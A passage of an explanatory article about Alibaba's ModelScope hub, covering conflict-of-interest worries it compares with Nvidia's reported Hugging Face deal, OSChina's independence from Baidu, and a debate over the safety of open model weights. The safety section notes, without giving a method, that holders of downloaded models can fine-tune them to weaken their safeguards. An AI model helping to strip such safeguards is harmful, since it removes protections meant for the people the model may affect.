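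Developers had already objected in August, when news of Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face leaked. *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reported fears that search rankings and default settings would come to favour Nvidia. The same concern could apply to Alibaba and ModelScope. Alibaba's conflict of interest may be sharper, since its Qwen models compete directly with those that Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek upload. Few of the companies on Hugging Face make chips, although Nvidia has also published over 500 models.

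OSChina, which runs a competing Chinese hub, told TMTPost that a community should stay independent of large companies. It had bought back control from Baidu in 2023, reducing Baidu's stake from about 52 to 14 per cent. OSChina is preparing to go public, so it has an interest in advertising its independence.

### Safety

Alibaba did not discuss misuse in its launch releases, and Zhou did not raise it in his interview. By April 2026 ModelScope had taken a position, with Dai and colleagues arguing that openness is the best way to improve safety because more people can find and correct a model's faults if they can examine its weights and training methods. The main objection is that, although ModelScope can remove a model from its site and the developer can publish a corrected version, neither can change the copies people have already downloaded. Someone with a copy can also fine-tune it to weaken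 its safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can correct a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. This difference matters much more for a model that could help someone break into computer systems than for one that turns portraits into cartoons.
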